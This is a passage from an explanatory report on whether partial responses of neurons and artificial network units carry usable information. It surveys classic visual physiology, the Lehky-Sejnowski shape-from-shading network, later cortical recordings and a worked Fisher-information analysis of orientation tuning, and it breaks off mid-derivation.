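# Feature detectors and graded filters: do a unit's partial responses carry usable information?

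## What are a feature detector and a graded filter?

In neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks, a feature detector is a unit that responds strongly to one specific kind of input and little to anything else, so its response signals that the input is present. A graded filter is a unit whose response varies continuously over many inputs and can convey a value along some dimension, such as the tilt of a line. Both descriptions come from recordings that physiologists made in animals' visual systems between the 1950s and the 1980s, often from the same kinds of cell. The main difference is that a detector's weaker responses look like near misses or errors, while a filter's weaker responses are measurements of the input.

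In this report, a "unit" is a neuron in a brain, a neuron in an artificial network, or a learned feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has an activation on every input, usually zero, and researchers tend to name the feature after the inputs that activate it most.

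### One cell and its responses

Suppose a cell in the primary visual cortex, or striate cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, fires 40 electrical impulses ("spikes") per second when a vertical bar crosses a small patch of the visual field. It fires 20 per second when the bar tilts 21 degrees to either side, and almost none when the bar is horizontal. These firing rates are invented, but the tuning width is typical. *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex* (De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell, 1982) reports a median orientation bandwidth of 42 degrees in monkeys.

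The patch is the cell's receptive field, and the vertical bar is its preferred stimulus, the input that makes it respond most strongly. Its tuning curve is a graph of its average response against the angle of the bar. Its baseline is its activity when no relevant input is present. This is very low in the striate cortex, where De Valois and colleagues recorded medians of 0.25 and 1.0 spikes per second in the two main classes of cell. A partial response is any response between the baseline and the maximum, such as the 20 spikes per second for the tilted bar. The cell's response profile consists of its strong, weak and suppressed responses across the whole range of inputs. It covers much more than one tuning curve because the cell also reacts to the bar's width, contrast and position.

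"Receptive field" has itself changed its meaning, as Pitkow and Meister, in *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems*, recount. In 1906 it meant the area of a dog's skin where a touch would set off scratching. Physiologists later applied it to single neurons, then added the places where a stimulus lowers the firing rate, and now use it for a full set of weights, one for each point in space and each moment in the recent past. If the list of numbers $\mathbf{S}$ describes the stimulus and $\mathbf{L}$ holds the weights, the standard model of the response is

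$$r = N(\mathbf{S} \cdot \mathbf{L})$$

The cell multiplies each part of the stimulus by its weight and adds up the results. Engineers call this weighted sum a filter. The function $N$ then turns the sum into a firing rate, which cannot fall below zero or rise without limit. The output looks like a detector's if $N$ stays at zero until the sum is large and then jumps, and is graded if $N$ climbs gently. Any two stimuli with the same weighted sum produce the same firing rate, so a partial response can be ambiguous. For example, a faint vertical bar and a bold tilted one can both yield 20 spikes per second.

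The model is a simplification. Pitkow and Meister note that it often predicts responses to simple artificial stimuli well but fails badly on natural ones, and that a cell's measured weights can change just because the light gets brighter.

### How cells became detectors

The description of units as detectors took hold with *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). Earlier physiologists had mostly probed the retina with small spots of light. Lettvin's group placed a frog's eye before an aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move dark shapes around the inside, while recording from single fibres of the optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity in a fibre, then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that changing everything else made little difference. People still label units in brains and machines in roughly this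 way.

They found four main types of fibre and named them after the operations they seemed to perform: sustained contrast detection, net convexity detection, moving edge detection and net dimming detection. The convexity detectors became famous because they respond well to a stimulus much like a fly. Such a fibre responded well when the experimenters moved a dark square through its receptive field corner first, but not when they moved it edge first. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded very well when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

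Yet the paper by Lettvin and colleagues reports many graded responses. A convexity detector fired more as the object's boundary became more curved, up to a limit. Moving-edge detectors fired faster as the edge sped up. A dimming detector's response depended on how much and how quickly the light fell, and on how near the dimming was to the centre of the field. Another small group of fibres had no distinct receptive field and fired more the darker it was, so they are graded filters by any definition. Lettvin and colleagues also confined their interpretation to the frog.

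David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the approach to the cat's cortex, where they found that cells responded much more strongly to bars and edges at the right angle than to spots. In 1962 they distinguished "simple" cells, whose receptive fields divide into regions that light excites and regions that light suppresses, from "complex" cells, which respond to a bar at the right angle almost anywhere in the field. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, restated their explanation in terms of logic. A simple cell sums inputs from a particular set of earlier cells and responds weakly to part of a bar but strongly to the whole, which is roughly an AND. A complex cell takes input from many cells with the same orientation but different positions, which is roughly an OR. In this scheme, stacking the two operations could in principle build detectors for quite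 elaborate patterns.

Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had recorded from the frog's retina, recognised a weakness in his own account. He wrote that logical schemes treat their variables as binary, but nerve cells are not binary. His best-known statement of the detector view, the 1972 essay *Single Units and Sensation*, accordingly allows for degrees. It sets out a "neuron doctrine" in five propositions that Barlow called dogmas, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. The fifth is that a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present. The classic detector was therefore graded, with each neuron standing for one kind of pattern and its firing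 rate indicating how strongly the evidence supports that pattern's presence.

### Bars or gratings?

Barlow (1961) considered both the hypothesis that sensory relays detect "passwords" of special significance to the animal and the hypothesis that they are filters whose characteristics other parts of the nervous system can adjust. In the 1970s and 1980s, vision scientists made the filter idea more exact by borrowing from the analysis of sound.

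A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. In a sine-wave grating, the brightness rises and falls smoothly across the stripes. Its spatial frequency is the number of cycles per degree of visual angle, so finer stripes have a higher frequency. De Valois and colleagues drifted such gratings across the receptive fields of 358 cells in macaque striate cortex and measured the contrast each cell needed at each frequency to reach a fixed level of response. Most cells responded to a limited band of frequencies and lost sensitivity on both sides of it. The median bandwidth was about 1.4 octaves in simple cells and 1.5 in complex cells, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. Among cells serving the centre of gaze, some were most sensitive at 0.5 cycles per degree and others at 15.

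These cells could be bar detectors that incidentally responded to gratings, or frequency filters that incidentally responded to bars. Peter Schiller and colleagues had reported in 1976 that cortical cells responded narrowly to sine-wave gratings and broadly to square-wave gratings, whose stripes have sharp edges. They concluded that the cells served to detect bars and sharp stripes, and that a system built on sine waves would be useful only for blurred patterns.

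De Valois and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same finding. A square-wave grating is a sum of sine waves at its basic frequency, three times that frequency, five times, and so on, each weaker than the last. A cell that passes frequencies between 2 and 5 cycles per degree should therefore respond to a square-wave grating of only 1 cycle per degree, because the grating contains a component at 3. This explains how a cell that responds to a narrow range of sine waves can respond to a broad range of square-wave gratings. They compared bars to clicks. Units in the inner ear respond to clicks of many widths but only a narrow range of pure tones, and nobody infers from this that the ear analyses sound into clicks. They argued that images should be analysed into the stimuli that cells discriminate most finely, and that the relative firing rates of an array of such filters could specify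 any image.

The argument about square waves is strong because it predicts a result that looked like an objection. The argument from selectivity is less secure because it assumes that later stages use whichever dimension the cells separate best, and recordings from the cells alone cannot show that. For simple cells, the choice between the two descriptions is also partly a choice of notation. Where a cell adds up light linearly across its receptive field, the receptive field profile and the frequency tuning curve can each be calculated from the other. In *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978) found that the profiles they measured with lines agreed with the ones they predicted from gratings.

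Observers still disagree about what a moderate response means. When the cell responds a little to the coarse square-wave grating, someone who calls it a bar detector sees a weak reaction to bars of the wrong width, while someone who calls it a filter sees a fair measurement of how much of the pattern lies near 3 cycles per degree.

### Four readings of a partial response

If the cell that fires at 40 spikes per second for a vertical bar is now firing at 20, we can interpret this in at least four ways.

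A partial response may be noise. Firing rates fluctuate from one presentation to the next, and a cell can also respond spuriously to a stimulus that shares a few properties with its preferred one. Barlow thought the central puzzle of pattern recognition was how a cell avoids such accidental responses, and he and William Levick proposed that inhibitory cells veto them in the rabbit's retina. If partial responses are the ones this veto missed, a threshold somewhere above 20 would improve a later stage's performance by filtering them out.

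Barlow thought that the firing rate represents the degree of certainty that the preferred feature is present. He worked this out for an idealised "on" unit, whose trigger feature is an increase in light. The unit's signal is the negative logarithm (base 10) of the probability of the observed light, assuming no increase has occurred. If the unit has adapted to an average of 100 quanta of light per unit of time, chance makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 110 or more then occurs by chance about one time in six, which gives a signal of 0.8, and a count of 130 or more occurs about once in 740, which gives a signal of 2.9. If the unit has instead adapted to 1,000 quanta, the standard deviation is about 32, and a 10 per cent rise to 1,100 gives a signal of 3.1. The same proportional increase is therefore stronger evidence in bright light than in dim light.

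Barlow and Levick's recordings from the cat's retina partly fit this pattern. The curves grew steeper at higher light levels, although real cells levelled off at about 100 impulses per second. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a cell that signalled the size of the change, rescaled for the background, could produce similar curves. Barlow pointed out that a later stage must combine the calculated signal with how likely an increase was beforehand to get the probability that the light increased.

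A third possibility is that the rate conveys a value along a dimension. A rate of 20 spikes per second would then mean a tilt of about 21 degrees, and the cell would be no less informative there than at its peak. De Valois's array of filters works this way, with the relative rates of many cells resolving the ambiguity in any one cell's rate. The frog's dimming detector also conveys a value. The certainty and value readings differ when the stimulus is perfectly clear. If a bold, sharp bar is tilted 21 degrees, a rate of 20 makes sense as a measure of tilt but is an odd measure of doubt about whether the bar is vertical.

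Finally, a partial response may signal a different feature from the one that produces the peak response. A cell might fire at 40 for vertical bars and at around 20 for a texture that neither contains nor resembles a vertical bar. Nobody could guess this second feature from the preferred stimulus. An orientation tuning curve would not reveal it either, because the experimenter varies only the angle of a bar. Finding it would take a broad sample of inputs, including many that drive the cell only moderately.

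### Present, used, and named

Evidence for any of these readings can bear on three separate questions, and writers on the subject often run them together.

One question is whether a cell's partial responses contain information about the stimulus. They contain information about the tilt of a bar, for example, if an experimenter can use them to estimate the tilt better than by guessing. This depends only on the statistical relation between stimulus and response, so it would be true even if the cell were connected to nothing.

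A unit's activity may carry information that nothing downstream uses. A downstream reader is any later unit, layer or behaviour that takes the unit's activity as input, and the unit's projective field is the pattern of its connections to the units that read it. If rates below 30 have no effect on any reader, an experimenter can use the information in a rate of 20 but the animal cannot. The usual test is ablation, which means removing or silencing a unit, or part of its range, to see what changes downstream. Parker and Newsome (1998) argue similarly that anatomy and physiology offer clues to what a whole brain region does for perception, but that the only direct approach is to examine its contribution to a particular perceptual task.

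Behaviour can sometimes settle part of the question without surgery. De Valois and colleagues observed that simple cells respond in opposite directions to white and black at the same location, while complex cells respond identically to both. Because people can tell white from black, complex cells cannot be the only output of the striate cortex, and simple cells must also send signals onward. This is a good argument that later stages use the simple cells' responses, but it does not establish that they use graded differences in those responses, such as the difference between 20 and 40 spikes per second.

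A unit's representational profile is what it conveys across its whole response profile, not only at its peak, so a name taken from its preferred stimulus is incomplete. Whether the name should change depends partly on its purpose. "Vertical cell" may be good enough for finding the cell again, but it may mislead someone who wants to predict what will happen downstream when a bar tilts. The right name can also depend on the unit's surroundings. Pitkow and Meister describe a typist whose thumb moves only to type a space, which makes a motor neuron controlling that thumb a perfectly selective detector of the gaps between handwritten words. When the typist cycles home and uses the same thumb to ring a bell at pedestrians, the neuron becomes a pedestrian detector.

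The neuroscientist David Marr raised a related objection to Barlow's first dogma, which says that describing how nerve cells respond to and influence one another is enough to understand the nervous system. In a passage quoted by Information Philosopher, Marr agreed that nothing else is looking at what the cells are doing, but said the dogma leaves out the theory of what is being computed. The same gap affects the choice between "detector" and "filter", because a complete list of a cell's firing rates does not show whether the task requires deciding whether a bar is vertical or estimating its tilt.

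## Can a network compute with units that are only partly active?

The designer of an artificial network chooses its task and can inspect every connection, whereas nobody can look up the task that a brain cell's firing rates serve. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, biophysicists at Johns Hopkins University, used this advantage in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988). They trained a small network to work out how surfaces curve from the shading in images that contained no edges. The units in its middle layer came to resemble the bar and edge detectors of the visual cortex.

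### The task

A smooth surface can bend by different amounts in different directions at the same point. A cylinder, for example, bends around its girth but not along its length. The largest and smallest curvatures at a point are called the principal curvatures, and their directions are always at right angles. The network had to output the two principal curvatures and the direction of the larger one.

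This is difficult because shading depends on the light as well as the surface. Near the top of a gentle bump that faces the viewer, the height falls away roughly as $\frac{1}{2}(k_1x^2 + k_2y^2)$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the principal curvatures. For a hollow, both are negative. If the surface is matte and the light comes from the direction $(a, b, c)$, with $c$ measured towards the viewer, the brightness is approximately

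$$I \approx c + a k_1 x + b k_2 y - \frac{c}{2}\left(k_1^2x^2 + k_2^2y^2\right)$$

Every curvature in this formula is multiplied by a component of the light's direction, so a steeper gradient could mean a more curved surface or a light further to the side. Reversing the signs of $k_1$, $k_2$, $a$ and $b$ leaves the image unchanged, so a bump lit from above can look identical to a hollow lit from below.

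In their course chapter *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) removed the second ambiguity by assumption. The light always came from above, and the two curvatures always had the same sign, so each surface was a bump or a hollow, not a saddle. They generated 2,000 images of such surfaces, varying the direction of the light, the size and orientation of the curvatures and the position of the centre. They left out sharp boundaries so that shading would be the only cue.

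### The network

The input layer had 122 units in two overlapping hexagonal arrays of 61. Units in one array were excited by light at the centre of a small patch and inhibited by light around the centre, and units in the other did the opposite. Cells in the retina and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex have similar receptive fields. These units roughly measure the second derivative of brightness, which removes the terms $a k_1 x$ and $b k_2 y$ from the formula above and so reduces the effect of the light's direction. The sign of the curvature then appears only in smaller terms that the approximation omits.

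The input units fed 27 "hidden" units, so called because they are neither the input nor the output of the network. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a threshold term to get a total $E$, then converts the total into an output between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E}}$$

The output changes fastest with $E$ when the output is near 0.5, and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1. A unit is therefore most sensitive to small differences in its input when it is in the middle of its range.

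The hidden units fed 24 output units, arranged in four rows and six columns. Each column responded most to a different orientation of the surface. Two rows represented the smaller curvature, one for bumps and one for hollows, and the other two represented the larger curvature in the same way. Each output unit was designed as a graded filter, so its activity alone was ambiguous, and only the relative activities of several units could specify a surface. Sejnowski and Lehky compared this to colour vision, where three broadly tuned types of receptor together distinguish very many colours.

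Sejnowski and Lehky designed the input and output layers by hand but trained the hidden units with a learning algorithm called backpropagation. The connections began with small random strengths. After each image, the algorithm compared the 24 outputs with the correct values, traced the error back through the network, and changed every connection slightly to reduce that error. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, where 1 would be perfect. The network also performed well on new images.

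The network was good at identifying which way a surface was bent and whether it bulged or dipped. The output units' orientation curves overlapped, which allowed fine distinctions, but their curvature curves did not, so the network represented the amount of curvature poorly, as the 1987 chapter acknowledges.

### Bar detectors that had never seen a bar

Most of the hidden units developed receptive fields with excitatory and inhibitory regions at a particular angle, much like the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described. Similar patterns appeared every time Sejnowski and Lehky retrained the network from different random connections. When probed with bars of light, the output units preferred a particular angle, responded evenly across their receptive fields and were suppressed if the bar was too long, as are some complex cells in the cortex. The preference for an angle is unsurprising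 because these units were trained to report orientation, but they were not trained to respond to a bar's length.

The network learned its task without seeing a bar. But a bar of light falling on a hidden unit's excitatory regions would tend to activate it, so a physiologist who probed these units with bars might well have called them bar detectors. Sejnowski and Lehky pointed out that such cells in the cortex also respond to gradual shading, though less strongly than to bars and edges.

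The network's output layer must have used the hidden units' responses to shading, because it received information about the image only through those units. This is stronger evidence than a recording from a cortical cell could provide, because we know which output units use the responses, and their outputs are mostly correct.

Lehky and Sejnowski's network shows that units shaped like bar detectors can compute with their responses to shading, but not that they can do so while also detecting bars, because they never had to do both during training. In a real scene, an object's outline might drive a unit so strongly that it obscured the weaker effect of the surface beside it. A network trained to handle both might use separate units for outlines and surfaces, or learn to use the same units for both.

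### The projective field

The function of the hidden units was clear from their outgoing connections but not from their receptive fields. Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with its receptive field.

The hidden units' projective fields showed that they had different functions. Some units had connections that varied across the six orientation columns but little between the rows, so they mainly signaled which way the surface was bent. Others had connections that varied between the rows but little across the columns. One of these strongly inhibited the output units for bumps of any orientation, which helped distinguish bumps from hollows. A few units with circular receptive fields distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller. A unit with an oriented receptive field could therefore signal either orientation or whether the surface bulged,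 and its function could be identified only from its outgoing connections.

This method is much harder to use in a brain. Sejnowski and Lehky could interpret a connection to an output unit because they had decided what that unit meant. A cell in the primary visual cortex sends signals to cells whose own meaning is in dispute, and those cells have projective fields of their own. Sejnowski and Lehky note in their chapter that physiologists can infer a real cell's projective field only indirectly, by studying the next stage of processing. They also warn that some hidden units may have worked in combinations that are invisible when each unit is examined alone. Nearly twenty years later, Sejnowski still posed the projective fields of cortical neurons as his open problem in *23 problems in systems neuroscience* (van Hemmen and Sejnowski, 2006), a book in which each expert posed one.

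### Detector or filter?

The projective fields show how each hidden unit affected the output layer, but not whether it acted as a detector or as a filter. Across many images, a detector should usually be almost fully on or almost fully off, while a filter should be partly active most of the time.

A histogram of a unit's activity would distinguish a filter from a detector. A filter's histogram would have a single peak in the middle of the unit's range, and a detector's would have two peaks, one at each extreme.

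The test is appealing because it uses the whole response profile instead of only the preferred stimulus, and because it fits the S-shaped function. A unit whose responses peak in the middle of its range operates where its output is most sensitive to small changes in input. If the responses peak at both extremes instead, the unit removes most of the differences among the images on each side.

But the histogram depends on both the unit and the set of images. In an invented example, a unit's total input is half the curvature of the surface. Surfaces with curvatures of 8 and −8 produce outputs of 0.98 and 0.02, so a set of such surfaces gives a histogram with a peak at each extreme. If all the curvatures lie between −1 and 1, the same unit with the same connections stays between 0.38 and 0.62, and its histogram has a single peak in the middle. The actual training set contained bumps and hollows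 but no saddles, which gave a unit that responds to the sign of curvature two distinct groups to separate. An orientation unit received a continuous range of angles, so the two units' histograms could differ because of the images alone.

The test also has no category for a unit that is silent on most images but occasionally fires strongly. A histogram of that unit's responses would have one peak near zero and a long tail. Many cells in the visual cortex, where baseline firing rates are very low, may fit this pattern better than either of the other two.

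An experimenter can test whether a hidden unit's partial responses matter by removing the unit (ablation) and measuring how far the outputs move from the correct values. A small shift would not prove that the responses were useless.

The size of the loss also depends on how many units carry the same information. If ten units carry similar information about orientation, the output layer can work without any one of them but would fail if all ten were removed. If only a few units indicate whether a surface bulges, each one matters more. Sejnowski and Lehky found that about 20 hidden units were enough for the network's best performance, and that the others could be removed without any loss. A fair comparison of the two kinds of unit would require removing all the orientation units together, and then all the units that distinguish bumps from hollows.

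Removing a detector from a network of this kind has the same effect as fixing its output at 0, unless someone adjusts the later thresholds to compensate. If the detector's output is normally near 0 for hollows and near 1 for bumps, the ablated network would receive the signal for a hollow on every image, including images of bumps. Some of the damage could therefore come from false information as well as missing information.

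Ablation would not isolate the value of partial responses either, because it removes strong and weak responses together. A more direct test would keep each unit but round its output to 0 or 1. If the orientation estimates then got much worse, the network must have depended on the values in between.

### Are partly active cells wasted?

In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), the philosopher Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski used the network to argue about the brain. They noted that most cells in the visual cortex respond best to oriented bars and slits, and that researchers had widely assumed these cells' function was to detect the boundaries of objects. Yet boundaries take up little of a typical image. Most of it consists of shaded or textured surfaces, which partly activate the same cells. If the cells only detect boundaries, then only a small fraction of them carry useful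 information about the image at any moment, which seems wasteful. Churchland and Sejnowski suggested that the partly active cells might be helping to compute the shape of the surfaces.

Physiologists commonly inferred a cell's function from its receptive field, assuming that a cell that responds best to edges is there to find them. The network's hidden units had receptive fields suited to finding edges, but they did a different job. Churchland and Sejnowski called this rule of inference "untenable" and argued that a unit's function becomes clear only when one also examines its projective field.

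One counterexample is enough to establish the general conclusion that a receptive field does not determine a function, but it does not show that receptive fields are poor evidence of function. Inferring function from receptive fields can fail in a network trained on unusual images without edges and still work well for the cortex of an animal that sees edges all the time.

The argument that seldom-active units are wasteful is weaker. An array of boundary detectors would need cells for every position, angle and scale, even if each were seldom active. A silent cell is still informative, since it indicates that there is probably no boundary there, and it uses less energy than a spiking one. Another of Barlow's dogmas is that sensory systems aim for the most complete representation with the fewest active neurons, and on that view a population in which most cells are quiet is working well.

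Barlow's economy does not explain the partial activity. If shaded surfaces regularly raise the firing rates of boundary detectors, the brain uses energy to produce spikes that carry no information about boundaries. Either a later stage discards these spikes or something uses them. The network makes the second possibility credible because the responses contain enough information to recover orientation and the sign of curvature, and a simple learning rule can find it. It cannot show that the cortex does the same. Backpropagation found one solution to a problem that Lehky and Sejnowski had chosen, and as Churchland and Sejnowski acknowledged, real neurons cannot send error signals backwards along the fibres that carried the original signal.

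More recent models have kept the local approach plausible. The model in *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* estimates a measure of surface curvature independently in each receptive field, without first working out the lighting. *Computational Model for Human 3D Shape Perception From a Single Specular Image* uses the direction in which brightness increases as a cue to whether a surface bulges or dips, and notes that a filter like those in the primary visual cortex (V1) could supply this cue. These models strengthen the case that early visual cells could help compute shape, but they show only that this is possible.

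### Looking for shape from shading in the cortex

Sejnowski and Lehky proposed the obvious experiment in 1987, which was to show shaded surfaces to cortical cells and record what happened.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2002), in *Neural activity in early visual cortex reflects behavioral experience*, ran a similar experiment in V1 and neighbouring V2 of two macaques. They filled a screen with discs shaded to look like bumps or hollows. People immediately notice a single bump among many hollows, an effect known as pop-out. Flat black-and-white patterns pop out less readily, even though their contrast is stronger.

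About 70 per cent of the V1 cells they encountered responded to at least one of the shaded stimuli, which supports Churchland and Sejnowski's premise that shading activates early visual cells. Between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, V1 cells fired about 1.5 to 2 times as strongly to the flat black and white patterns as to the shaded discs.

To test sensitivity to apparent shape, Lee and colleagues compared each V1 cell's response to a disc that differed from its surroundings with its response to the same disc among identical ones. Before the monkeys had used the stimuli in a task, the two responses differed little or not at all. After the monkeys had learned to find the odd disc, V1 cells responded more strongly to it when it was shaded, starting about 100 milliseconds after it appeared. The delay and the effect of training suggest that V1 received information about shape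 from later areas rather than computing it alone.

That is some evidence that V1 does not finish computing shape from shading, but it does not contradict the network. The experiment measured how a disc's surroundings changed a cell's response, not whether responses to single discs carried information about curvature. The network's hidden units were an intermediate step, and they too might not have responded any differently to a bump because it was surrounded by hollows. The cells' early, moderate responses could still have been used to compute shape elsewhere.

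The most direct evidence comes from V4, a later visual area that processes the shapes of objects. In *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009) studied 119 responsive cells in two monkeys. The monkeys saw up to eight lumpy, sphere-like objects, each lit from four directions. They also saw flat-looking versions made by rearranging the same patches, scrambling the pixels or reducing the shading to two shades of grey.

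Individual cells were weak detectors of solid shape. Only 23 of the 119 met the study's threshold for strong selectivity among the objects. Seventy-eight per cent responded differently to the solid-looking and flat-looking versions, but they did not consistently respond more to the solid ones. Of the 60 cells that clearly distinguished the shaded objects from the rearranged patches, 24 responded more to the objects and 36 more to the patches.

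The cells distinguished shaded objects better as a group. When Arcizet and colleagues sorted the images by the pattern of activity they produced across 40 cells, one cluster contained all 32 shaded objects and only five of the flat-looking images. In another group of 53 cells, 14 of the 16 shaded objects fell into one cluster and all the two-tone versions into another. A search for cells that fire most to solid objects would have missed much of this information, because a cell that responds less to a solid object also helps to distinguish it.

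This fits the idea of graded filters but is less than the network achieved. The clusters separated kinds of image and, in one group of cells, directions of light, but not individual shapes. The monkeys were only fixating on a spot, so the experiment could not show whether they used any of this information to perceive shape.

Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, found much clearer signals in V4 by adapting their test shapes to each cell. They began with random solid shapes, picked the ones that made a cell fire most, and bred new shapes from them over several generations. They also showed each cell flat versions with the same outlines and calculated a solid preference index, which runs from −1 for a cell that responds only to flat shapes to 1 for a cell that responds only to solid ones. Of 143 cells, 94 had an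 index above zero. Many were tuned to the three-dimensional geometry of a fragment of the shape, such as a shaft pointing away from the viewer or a curved limb.

Cells that preferred solid shapes typically still responded to flat ones, at a lower rate, and for most cells the responses to the solid and flat versions were highly correlated across shapes. A cell's moderate response to a flat outline therefore carries information about the outline, not just about the absence of a solid object. Srinath and colleagues reported a similar mixture of preferences in the third layer of AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs.

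Cells may also combine information about surfaces and boundaries. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) reviews earlier recordings and describes a continuum in V4 from cells that prefer shapes to cells that prefer textures, with single neurons tuned partly independently for both. The 1988 network did not have to combine the two, though V4 is several processing steps beyond the simple cells that the network's hidden units resembled.

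Brain imaging in people has not settled where the brain computes shape from shading. *The Extraction of Depth Structure from Shading and Texture* cites a study by Georgieva and colleagues in which only one region, low on the side of the brain, responded selectively to shapes defined by shading. *Three-dimensional shape from shading is modulated by top-down attention* reports more activity in the parietal lobe when people judged whether a shaded stimulus bulged or dipped than when they judged its colour. *Generalized Representation of Stereoscopic Surface Shape and Orientation* reports that Dövencioğlu and colleagues found activity patterns in another area, V3B/KO, that distinguished bumps from hollows. They also found that patterns evoked by shading could help classify patterns evoked by the difference between the two eyes' views.

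Imaging can also miss graded codes. Arcizet and colleagues pointed out that if a region mixes cells that prefer solid objects with equally responsive cells that prefer flat ones, its total activity will be about the same for both. Imaging will then show no preference for solidity, although the cells together distinguish the two kinds of object well.

None of these studies traces the step that Lehky and Sejnowski modelled, from oriented receptive fields in V1 to curvature in a later area. Recordings have found partial responses to shading in V1 and signals for solid shape in later areas. Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025), in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, wrote that "almost nothing is known" about how the brain computes such shape signals from lower-level inputs, and turned to artificial networks for hypotheses. To show that the cortex uses the partial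 responses, an experimenter would have to alter V1 cells' moderate activity while an animal looks at a smooth surface, and find that this changes the shape signals in V4 or the animal's judgement of the shape.

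## How much can be read from a response below the peak?

Small changes in a stimulus are easier to read from a cell's moderate responses than from its strongest ones. A tuning curve is flat at the top, so a slight tilt of the preferred bar hardly changes the firing rate. On the curve's sloping sides, the same tilt changes the rate considerably. The information a later stage could get from those responses depends on how steep the slope is and how much the cell's firing varies when the same stimulus is repeated.

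### Reading a tilt from one cell

Suppose a cell's average firing rate follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve:

$$f(\theta) = 50\,e^{-\theta^2/(2 \times 20^2)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle in degrees between the bar and the cell's preferred orientation. The cell fires 50 spikes per second at its peak, its curve has a width (standard deviation) of 20 degrees, and its baseline is zero. A later stage counts the cell's spikes for half a second. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This is a common approximation for cortical cells.

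A 5-degree turn changes the average spike count less at the peak of this curve than on its slope. At the peak, the turn lowers the average from 25 spikes to 24.2, while the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5. A bar 28 degrees from the preferred orientation produces 9.2 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Turning it 5 degrees closer raises the average to 12.7, a change slightly larger than that standard deviation.

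Fisher information gives this comparison a number at every orientation. It measures how quickly the probabilities of the possible responses change as the stimulus changes. For a Poisson cell and a counting window of $T$ seconds, it is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{T f'(\theta)^2}{f(\theta)}$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the tuning curve. A steeper slope increases the information, and a higher rate reduces it because the counts are noisier. If an estimate of orientation is right on average, its standard deviation cannot be smaller than $1/\sqrt{J}$.

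The slope of the Gaussian curve is $-\theta f(\theta)/20^2$, which gives

$$J(\theta) = 0.5 \times 50 \times \frac{\theta^2}{20^4}\, e^{-\theta^2/(2 \times 20^2)}$$

$J$ is zero at the peak and largest where $\theta^2 = 2 \times 20^2$, about 28 degrees to either side. There the cell fires at 18.4 spikes per second, 37 per cent of its maximum, and $J$ is 0.046, so the smallest possible error is about 4.7 degrees. At 20 degrees, where the curve is steepest, the smallest possible error is 5.1 degrees, because the cell fires faster and its counts are noisier.

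Baseline firing increases the error because it adds noise without adding slope. If the cell also fired 5 spikes per second regardless of the stimulus, the best point would move in to 26 degrees and the error there would rise to 5.2 degrees. The error grows much more far from the peak, with the calculated value at 60 degrees rising from 13 degrees to 40. A baseline can therefore make the weakest responses nearly useless while moderate ones remain informative.

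### Why one rate is not enough

The figure of 4.7 degrees holds only if the reader already knows roughly where the bar is and how bold it is. Without that knowledge, a rate of 18.4 spikes per second could come from a bar tilted 28 degrees either way, or from a fainter bar at the preferred orientation. Counting spikes for longer would not distinguish these bars, because they all produce the same average rate.

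A second cell can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose it has the same tuning curve but prefers an orientation 30 degrees clockwise of the first cell's. With clockwise angles positive, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two rates is

$$\ln\frac{f_1(\theta)}{f_2(\theta)} = \frac{(\theta - 30)^2 - \theta^2}{800} = 1.125 - 0.075\,\theta$$

The squared terms cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio changes linearly with orientation, and each orientation has its own ratio. A bar at 10 degrees clockwise drives the two cells at 44.1 and 30.3 spikes per second, and a bar at 10 degrees anticlockwise drives them at 44.1 and 6.8. The first cell responds identically to both bars, but the logarithm of the ratio is 0.375 for the clockwise bar and 1.875 for the anticlockwise one. If lower contrast halves both rates, the ratio stays the same.

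Taking the ratio does not cancel the noise. For the bar at 10 degrees clockwise, the ratio of two half-second counts gives the orientation to within about 4.5 degrees, and halving both rates increases the error to 6.3 degrees. The method also requires contrast to multiply both rates by the same factor, which a baseline prevents. If each cell had a baseline of 5 spikes per second and the reader did not subtract it, the formula would give about −4 degrees for a bar at −10 degrees, and about −0.6 degrees at half contrast.

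Contrast also matters in real cells. Ghodrati, Zavitz and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast and luminance adaptation alter neuronal coding and perception of stimulus orientation*, measured how visual cortex encodes orientation after changes in contrast and overall brightness. How well the cells' activity distinguished orientations depended on both, and it changed as the cells adapted. Human observers' ability to tell orientations apart changed in a similar way.

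### From two cells to a population

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon, neuroscientists at New York University, worked out how a later stage could combine many such cells. The method in Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, is to calculate the likelihood of each possible stimulus, meaning the probability that it would have produced the spikes that actually occurred. For independent Poisson cells whose tuning curves add up to a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from terms that do not depend on $\theta$,

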